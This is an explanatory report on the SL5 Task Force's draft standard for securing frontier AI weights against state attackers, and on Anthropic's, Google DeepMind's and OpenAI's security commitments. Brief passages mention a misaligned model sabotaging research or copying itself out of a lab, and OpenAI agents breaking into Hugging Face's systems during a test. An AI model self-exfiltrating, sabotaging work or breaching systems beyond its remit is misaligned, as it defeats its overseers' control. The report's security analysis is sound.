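# The SL5 Task Force's security target and what frontier AI labs have committed to

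## What does the SL5 Task Force want labs to be able to do?

Frontier AI labs, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort based at the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, began in March 2025 to work out how labs could protect their weights and the related research from the most capable states. It is named after Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels of protection that the research organisation RAND published in 2024.

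In March 2026 the Task Force published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a list of security controls for reaching the top level. The draft is meant for the whole industry but does not require any lab to follow it. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it as individuals.

### Why weights are worth stealing

A frontier model's weights are the product of the money, data, chips and know-how used to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments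 a language model reads and writes). The thief can then run the model without the lab's restrictions and without anyone monitoring its use.

Weights are also easier to defend than most of what a lab owns. They take up terabytes, so copying them is slow and easier to notice, and most legitimate uses don't require free access to the whole file. Research ideas are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques behind AI progress and finds that some of them can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research, software, training inputs that an attacker could poison, and model outputs that an attacker could use to imitate the model, but their strictest controls apply to the weights.

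### Five levels, five attackers

RAND matches each level to the class of attacker it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to armed break-ins. They then assessed how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND introduces each defence at the lowest level where the attacker could realistically carry out the attack it blocks.

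SL1 should stop amateurs and hackers who fire off untargeted attacks. SL2 should stop professionals who take opportunities as they come but spend only moderate effort on any one target. Above that, the attackers and the defences change character:

| Level | Attacker | Handling of the weights | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated devices; authorised users work through a restricted software interface | Two |
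| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output; specialised hardware at every external interface | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | Eight |

RAND first accounts for insiders at SL3. It leaves them out of SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab at SL3 has to assume that the attacker may already be an employee, or may have studied the system for longer than its builders did. The lab therefore gives fewer people access, and gives them an interface that makes copying the weights difficult.

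At SL4, the attacker is a state running an operation that is routine for it, and the top nations can mount more than 100 of these a year. RAND assumes such attackers have many zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about) and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. At the critical points, labs can no longer trust software guarantees or general-purpose hardware, so they have to enforce the important limits in dedicated hardware. RAND also calls for confidential computing, which protects the weights while a processor is working on them.

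SL5 is meant to defend against the same states when they make one target a top priority. RAND is more cautious about this level, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations aimed at it, whereas a system at the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

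The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, there is no case for an SL5 programme. RAND's list of SL5 measures is a compromise among experts, and nobody has tested it against the kind of attacker it describes.

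### An option, with a date

Thiergart and colleagues describe that attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation would also draw on state infrastructure and on access that took decades to develop.

The SL5 Task Force's primary use case is a lab approaching fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Task Force argues that, at that stage, a frontier model is worth more for speeding up the lab's own research than for serving customers. Rival states then have strong reasons to steal it or to stop the lab from having it. On the default path, labs will probably reach this stage before SL5 exists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Task Force's draft also counts a misaligned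 model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as an insider threat, though version 0.1 contains no measures specific to this threat.

The Task Force wants labs to have "optionality". By 2028/2029 they should be able to reach SL5, and to activate it within six months of choosing to do so. The figures vary a little between documents. The Institute for Security and Technology's page on the project gives three to six months for activation, while *Lisa Thiergart*, its biography of the Task Force's leader, gives one to three. Thiergart's May 2025 talk *Security* set the horizon at three years, ideally less.

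The Task Force does not ask labs in any of these versions to promise SL5 once their models reach a given capability. Each organisation decides which of its own models are "covered models" that need SL5 protection, so a lab could build everything in the draft and never use it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, similarly proposes a national programme that would give the US government and American industry the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important.

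### Why the work has to start early

Six months is too short to put up a building or design a chip. A lab that wants the option must therefore pay for much of SL5 before it decides whether to use it. Three kinds of work set the pace:

- **Buildings.** Shielding against electromagnetic leakage belongs in the walls, and Thiergart and colleagues want engineers to plan it into construction as far as practicable.
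- **Chips.** Security features have to be in the silicon before tapeout, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. A customer who turns up after that has missed the chance to influence it.
- **Staff.** A lab needs a vetting pipeline, continuous monitoring and a good deal of legal work before it can trust anyone with the most sensitive roles.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is still at version 0.1 in the web edition updated on June 4, 2026. This version covers only the parts of SL5 with the longest lead times, and has 43 controls in ten families. The controls add to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. A lab that implemented the whole draft would still have plenty to do to reach SL5, including implementing most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

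### The isolated network and the enclaves

Under the draft, a lab develops, trains and internally uses its covered models on an air-gapped "SL5 Network", which has no network connection to the outside. The network may span several sites. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Outside data stays in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening for poisoned or malicious content.

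The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible components, so a lab could not serve customers over the internet from inside it. This fits the profile *Lisa Thiergart* on the website of MATS, a research-mentoring programme, which describes the goal as SL5 for labs' "core internal operations". RAND had already noted that supporting models in public production at SL5 would take further research and development.

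Within the network, Weight Enclaves hold the systems that use the weights directly to train, fine-tune and run the model and to study its internals. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there, and nobody may program interactively. Experiments that AI models write and execute themselves run on confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues chose this split so that automated research could move fast without putting unreviewed code on systems with direct access to the weights.

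### The cap on outgoing data

The draft places a physical, hardware-enforced limit on outbound bandwidth from each enclave. This control is attractive because it should hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Stealing the weights would take at least as long as their size divided by the bandwidth limit.

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the Standard. Stealing 2 terabytes of weights at 1 megabyte a second would take about 23 days. At 10 megabytes a second it would take a little over two days, and at 100 kilobytes a second about 230 days. Compressing the weights to half their size first would halve these times.

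Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a number for the cap. They leave organisations to set it according to the size of the model and their view of the threat, and the draft lists the specific thresholds as an open question. The June 2026 text of the control, the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, contains no figure either. The choice matters a great deal because 23 days is a short wait for an SL5 attacker, who has years, so the cap would have to be combined with detection. Stretching the same theft to five years would require a cap of roughly 13 kilobytes a second. At about five bytes a token, that allows some 2,500 tokens of text a second, perhaps too little for a lab that runs large numbers of AI researchers.

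The draft states that this control assumes the weights are far larger than the outputs a lab needs to send out. To keep those outputs small, a lab can strip the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, send aggregated results, or pass only a high-level plan to weaker models outside the enclave, which then carry out the experiment. RAND placed hardware limits on output at SL4, and its experts argued heatedly about them. Some considered rate limits extremely useful, with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to that work.

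### Chips, rooms and people

AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the server around them. The chip must receive data encrypted, decrypt it internally and encrypt it before sending it out. It must also run only signed code, prove its identity cryptographically, encrypt its traffic with other chips and resist physical tampering.

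Commercial products do not yet do all this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Current designs also lack a defence against an attacker who combines individually permitted operations to leak data.

The rooms follow ICD 705, the US intelligence community's construction directive for facilities that handle its most sensitive information. They have no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Everyone enters through interlocking doors that admit one authorised person at a time. Racks that process covered models have their own shielding, specified at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of any escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

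The draft sets out five sensitivity levels for staff, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which it presents as the closest a private company can come to government clearances. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances, and the two top levels add interviews with the candidate and with references. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. These two-person rules partly make up for the weakness of private vetting, since a spy who passes it still needs an accomplice.

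### What the draft leaves open

The first unresolved question that Thiergart and colleagues list is whether private vetting can be good enough at all. A company cannot search government records the way a clearance investigator can, and closely monitoring employees may conflict with state law in California and Illinois. The draft also offers no equivalent way to screen staff from other countries.

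If even several encryptors in series cannot protect a long-distance connection between sites from a state, labs would have to move large transfers on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several data centres might then become impractical, because the sites must keep exchanging large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchanges by courier for one form of training, but call the idea speculative. The June 2026 edition of the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists this problem, along with doubts about whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The draft also requires labs to screen incoming data, but acknowledges that the best available methods do not hold up against sophisticated attackers.

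The government could help labs at several of these points. It could support vetting through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority. It could also give labs access to encryptors that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for government use, to protect links between sites, and to its trusted chip suppliers for some hardware. Government help might also settle who inspects the buildings, since version 0.1 lets a lab's own chief security officer certify them and leaves open how much assurance that provides. The edition of Nevo's proposal that IFP published assigns part of the work to federal agencies and would have the NSA help develop better software auditing.

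## What has Anthropic committed to?

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protection against weight theft, the ASL-3 Security Standard. It has not committed to reaching SL4 or SL5. Its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), recommends that the whole industry meet roughly SL4 once models reach certain capabilities. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for Anthropic's own security, but the company calls these public goals, not hard commitments.

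### Who ASL-3 should stop

Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), the company's previous model did not need this level of protection, but models it was about to release might. ASL-3 combines a deployment standard, which makes the models harder to misuse, with a security standard, which protects the model weights.

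The ASL-3 security standard covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. A security blogger reports in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that it excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of stopping those attackers. RAND assumes that attackers have many zero-days at SL4 and above, so ASL-3 is not designed to meet SL4 or SL5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not place ASL-3 on RAND's scale.

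The August report lists ten security controls. They include limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved software can run. Anthropic also uses hardware security keys, divides its network into segments, monitors for unusual activity, and requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Several of these controls resemble those in the SL5 draft, but the draft is stricter. It requires hardware to enforce the bandwidth cap and one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted staff. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of its ten controls without saying which six, as ai.rud.is points out, so outsiders cannot tell how completely any one control applies.

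Anthropic's older list of plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, is more detailed but non-binding. Anthropic said many of the plans were already in place. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after using a hardware key, giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The plans also included fake weights to catch intruders and regular sweeps of the premises for surveillance devices.

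### The exclusion of insiders

Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Earlier versions of the RSP had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. RSP 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic's reason was that ASL-3 addresses the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These people are more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak (a prompt technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights. For the automation of AI research, Anthropic's main worry at that level was that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require theft.

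The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks because it covers only the people who steal the weights, not those they might pass them to. A single insider who put the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. The argument about AI research also fails once a model is good enough at research for a rival state to want it, which is the case that most concerns the SL5 Task Force.

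### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic's weights also sit on machines in other companies' data centres. Critics argue that this probably puts Anthropic in breach of ASL-3. The standard requires protection against corporate spies, and some employees of a data-centre provider can access the machines that hold the weights. If those employees could take the weights, Anthropic would not meet the standard, however well it guards its own systems.

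An Anthropic employee, speaking from personal impression, replied that the company was highly protected against everyone in scope, which they took to include provider staff with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. They said they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, and added that Anthropic could still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

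The reply accepts much of the critics' reading of the standard, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the providers' controls work. It leaves open whether the standard covers provider staff with authorised access, since they may fall under the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. There is too little public evidence to settle the disagreement. The August report gives the critics some support, since it lists new computing capacity from providers of uneven security maturity as one reason weights are getting harder to protect.

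RSP 3.4 requires only limited outside review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but a full external review is mandatory only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can also request a full external review.

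### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a promise about outcomes. Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. RSP 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, replaced this with two separate lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. RSP 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, keeps that division. Three of its capability thresholds bear directly on weight theft:

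| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
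| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and other key fields | Security research projects, central logs of AI development, analysis of those logs for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve the strength of its ASL-3 measures, but it says it cannot guarantee that they will work against attackers who keep adapting. It may replace one control with another if the protections remain equally robust. Anthropic has also stopped writing lists of required controls for future safety levels, which it found too rigid. It says developers should instead make a "strong argument" that theft of their weights will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe.

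Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument applies less well to security than to pausing. It holds for security when several labs have similar models, because a thief can target the lab with the weakest defences. But when one lab is clearly ahead, securing its weights helps whatever the other labs do, because nobody can steal an equivalent model elsewhere.

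In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the new policy naming SL4 and asking the industry to guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive. Anthropic recommends much stronger protection against insiders than it has committed to itself, since its own ASL-3 standard still excludes sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations through policy advocacy. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require a security programme that holds up against outsiders and insiders and is "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated state actors want the weights, but its security proposals don't specify a RAND security level. A law based on these proposals could leave regulators and labs arguing over whether SL4 was necessary.

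### SL4 against top-tier states

Anthropic's recommendation for automated AI research is that developers should be able to argue that weight theft, even by teams "backed by top-tier states", will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic says that achieving this "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". This is in tension with RAND's scale, which places top-priority operations by such states at SL5, because a model that could automate AI research would obviously be a top priority.

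Under the policy, developers need to defend their weights only against attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, so those bound by it need not treat one another as threats. SL4 might be enough if the most capable states joined such a regime and kept to it, because the remaining attackers would be weaker. Otherwise, the policy's test implies that developers need more than SL4.

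The wording allows for that, since Anthropic says "likely" and "roughly" and wants security calibrated to the strongest plausible attacker. The test also concerns catastrophic harm, so a developer could accept some risk of theft if it could show that the thief would gain little. That would be hard to show for a model that can do the work of a leading lab's research staff. RAND's doubt that labs could reach SL5 alone is a good practical reason to recommend SL4, but it does not make SL4 sufficient against these attackers.

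### When Anthropic would delay a model

Appendix A of the RSP contains commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them could require Anthropic to delay development or deployment, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument, along the lines of the industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is the closest the RSP comes to committing Anthropic to SL4. If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

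Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything. A competitor that greatly improved the security of its model weights could therefore put some pressure on Anthropic to follow.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it does not promise to. It also judges for itself which situation it is in, often with limited information about its rivals.

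### Which thresholds Anthropic's models have crossed

Anthropic treats its most capable models as having crossed the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, and protects them with ASL-3. It judged that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September it released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards.

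Anthropic does not believe the threshold for automated AI research has been crossed. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic says the model is well below the level of its human researchers and engineers. It also says that the model speeds up internal research in line with current trends, and that tests by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, were consistent with this.

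An unreleased model may be closer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model line at the time. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A model that a lab keeps for its own work fits the SL5 Task Force's main use case better than one sold to the public.

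The threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Dramatic acceleration means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If progress normally amounted to a ninefold increase in effective computing power a year, dramatic acceleration would require about an 81-fold increase in a year. RSP 3.4 clarified that steady progress does not count, even if it would slow sharply without AI tools.

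Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap nevertheless says the company's systems could plausibly automate such research fully or accelerate it dramatically as soon as early 2027. If so, the stronger recommendation and any duty to delay under Appendix A could apply within months.

### Testing an isolated network

The "moonshot" security projects are the part of the Roadmap closest to SL5. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of starting one to three of them by April 1. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and replaced goals, describes one candidate, a "mock secure research environment". This very small simulation of how Anthropic would work under extreme security would have isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. It would also measure the effect on productivity.

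Other candidates included confidential computing throughout model development, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a system in which even researchers could use models only through an interface. All three correspond to concerns in the SL5 draft or RAND's study. By April 2, Anthropic had chosen the mock environment and a method for proving which weights produced an output.

Anthropic was due to complete the first phase of the mock environment by May 15, with an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On May 5 it postponed this phase to September 30 to put the resources into more general hardening. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" in the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. The SL5 draft is built on an isolated network. The Task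 Force's target of 2028/2029 falls largely after that period, so Anthropic and the Task Force could both be right about what is feasible, but the isolation would then come too late for the models that need it.

Anthropic reported on October 19 that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built a prototype of its key workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, and had explored which systems would take longest to adapt for air-gapped operation. Anthropic spent most of its effort running workloads in prototype environments to test how much productivity would be lost. It did little on physical security, preferring other work. It also completed an inventory of the controls it needs and began putting them into production. It plans to deploy inference systems (which run trained models) in isolated environments "in the near future".

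This is real progress towards the network the SL5 draft describes, especially since Anthropic had doubted in May that isolation was feasible. But the draft requires an air gap around development and training as well as internal use, while Anthropic has announced isolation only for inference and has not said whether "isolated" will mean a complete air gap. The October update includes no productivity figures, costs or timetable, the information another lab would most need.

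Physical security is a larger gap, because software prototypes are of little use in estimating how long it would take to build the shielding and secure rooms in the SL5 draft.

The other project also produced a prototype, which runs on Anthropic's production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. The technique could reveal that an attacker had modified or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

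### Hardening by July 2027

The Roadmap's broadest security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. Anthropic describes this as a major hardening of its internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. In October, Anthropic added data-centre physical security and platform security, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more of its software directly on physical servers. It could include shielding in new buildings from the start, and owning them would reduce its dependence on the providers central to the ASL-3 dispute.

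By January 1, 2027, Anthropic also aims to keep comprehensive central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This would give Anthropic some defence against the insiders whom ASL-3 does not cover, although records alone can only help to detect a theft.

Anthropic says that security depends on the weakest link, which makes a "strong majority" an awkward measure of success. The company could meet the goal and still leave unfixed the weakness that an attacker would use. The deadline is also months after the earliest date on which Anthropic thinks its models might automate AI research.

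## What have Google DeepMind and OpenAI committed to?

Neither company has committed to SL5. Google DeepMind recommends security levels based on RAND's scale for models that reach certain capabilities, up to SL4 for fully automated AI research. It can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate. OpenAI lists security practices it requires for its more dangerous models, but doesn't name a RAND level or the attackers it expects to stop. In September 2026, it released a model at its highest danger level for cyberattacks, a level for which its published framework has no security standard.

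### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is the minimum a model must be able to do before it could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, pairs each CCL with a security level:

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Attackers the level addresses |
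|---|---|---|
| Substantially help with severe chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, or manipulate people on a large scale | 2+ | Professional opportunists, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |

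Google justifies level 2+ differently for each kind of misuse. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have limited resources and probably couldn't carry out the thefts that SL3 should stop. This argument has the same gap as Anthropic's argument for excluding sophisticated insiders, since a more capable thief could publish the weights.

For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, so it thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. This depends on defenders repairing flaws across many organisations faster than the thief can exploit them, perhaps without knowing that anyone had stolen the model.

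Google recommends only level 3 for accelerated AI research because it expects the acceleration to come from several models built into a company's workflows. A thief who took one model's weights would get only part of that system. This reason no longer applies once a model can automate the research itself. Google warns that a thief with enough computing power could then quickly develop capabilities far beyond those in the other CCLs, and it recommends "exceptional security" even if that substantially hinders innovation.

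Google does not explain why it stops at SL4, which, as with Anthropic's recommendation, leaves out top-priority state operations.

Google also adopts RAND's security goals but not its lists of concrete measures, which Google notes RAND did not intend as a compliance standard. This is a fair reading of RAND, but outsiders cannot then use RAND's measures to check whether Google has reached a level. Google's own descriptions of the levels are short. Level 4, for example, "may include" isolating the weights, improving data-centre security and leaving attackers fewer ways in.

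The timing could also be a problem. A model reaches the CCL for accelerating research only after it has been used to speed up AI progress. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below each CCL to get some warning, and it monitors its own research progress for signs of acceleration. But it may wait until a model reaches a CCL before choosing specific security measures, which would be too late for any that have to be designed into a building or a chip.

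### Recommendations with several ways out

Google will develop or deploy a model that has reached a CCL only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It can meet the security part of this test by applying the recommended security level or by finding that its existing security is adequate. It might find this because its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. It could also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

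The comparison with other developers is the weakest part of the test. If every lab used this comparison, they could all stay at the same low level of security and still call it adequate.

The levels are therefore recommendations. Google's firmer commitment is to make a judgement about security before it develops a model further or releases it. This still has some value because it covers models that Google keeps for its own research, while the company's safeguards against misuse by users apply only to external releases.

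Google's main reason for not promising more is that security at one company does little good if others leave similar models exposed. It says its recommendations would be of "limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them, and that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". This argument, like Anthropic's similar one, is much weaker when one company has a clear lead.

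The recommended security levels for misuse CCLs have risen. A member of the research organisation GovAI notes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that earlier versions recommended plain SL2 for them. Level 2+ adds measures such as teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers. The new version also introduces lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, and does not recommend a RAND level for them.

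The "+" brings Google's recommendation close to SL3, which RAND designed for many of the same attackers. One difference is that level 3 is the only level at which Google mentions measures to stop employees from gaining access on their own. Google uses the word "recommend" and offers the added measures as examples, although the GovAI post describes Google as committing to a higher standard.

Outsiders would struggle to find out whether Google had followed its own recommendations. The GovAI writer criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or when outside experts must be involved. When a model reaches a CCL, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, to support its review of deployment safeguards. For weight security, Google describes penetration tests and other assessments of its infrastructure, but it does not promise to publish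 the results or to disclose when its security is below the recommended level.

### What OpenAI requires at High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Version 2 (April 15, 2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of threat.

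OpenAI models rated High need appropriate security controls during development. The company says it "will require" practices including multi-factor authentication, access limited to what each job needs, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. It also requires round-the-clock security monitoring and regular third-party audits, with public summaries of the findings.

For AI self-improvement, these security controls are the only safeguard the framework specifically requires at High. A model reaches High when its help to OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wants to use this stage to make the large security investments it will need at Critical.

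OpenAI says its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to an intelligence agency. It also says these practices align with established frameworks, including NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the SL5 draft builds on. But organisations facing very different threats can use the same catalogue, so aligning with it does not show how strong OpenAI's protection is.

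*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, describes version 2 as clearer than its predecessor but objects that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This is partly right for weight security. An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows the particular practices it has committed to, but not whether those practices are enough, because OpenAI has not said which attackers they are meant to stop.

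A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, covers the security of model weights in more detail. It explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and controls access with measures such as multi-person approval and detailed logs. It also limits how fast staff can get data through interfaces to the model's parameters, screens employees and contractors, and restricts outgoing connections from the systems that run models.

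Because OpenAI relies on this document for legal compliance, it is the closest the company comes to a binding commitment on weight security. Its list of security measures does not include the confidential computing that RAND calls for at SL4. OpenAI gives no figure for the rate limit and does not say whether hardware enforces it. The document sorts models into risk tiers but lists the same security measures for all of them.

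### What OpenAI requires at Critical

For Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This rule applies in all three areas, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement capability as fully automated AI research. It would recognise this by either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. At that rate, an improvement like that from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks. This capability is close to the SL5 Task Force's primary use case. Anthropic and Google recommend SL4 for such a model, while OpenAI's framework requires halting development and does not specify a security standard.

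A commitment to halt is stronger on paper than a recommendation, but its strength depends on what would end the halt. OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself, with no required minimum. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can act without the company's internal safety advisers, although the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI may also weaken its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Google's, which allow Google to match the security of similar models without telling anyone.

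### Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

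OpenAI said it was introducing stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It did not describe the enhanced protections.

OpenAI was more specific about its research systems. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger isolation for code written by models and had designed new network controls so that a single compromised workload would not be enough to reach the internet without authorisation. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

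For security reasons, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It estimated that its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

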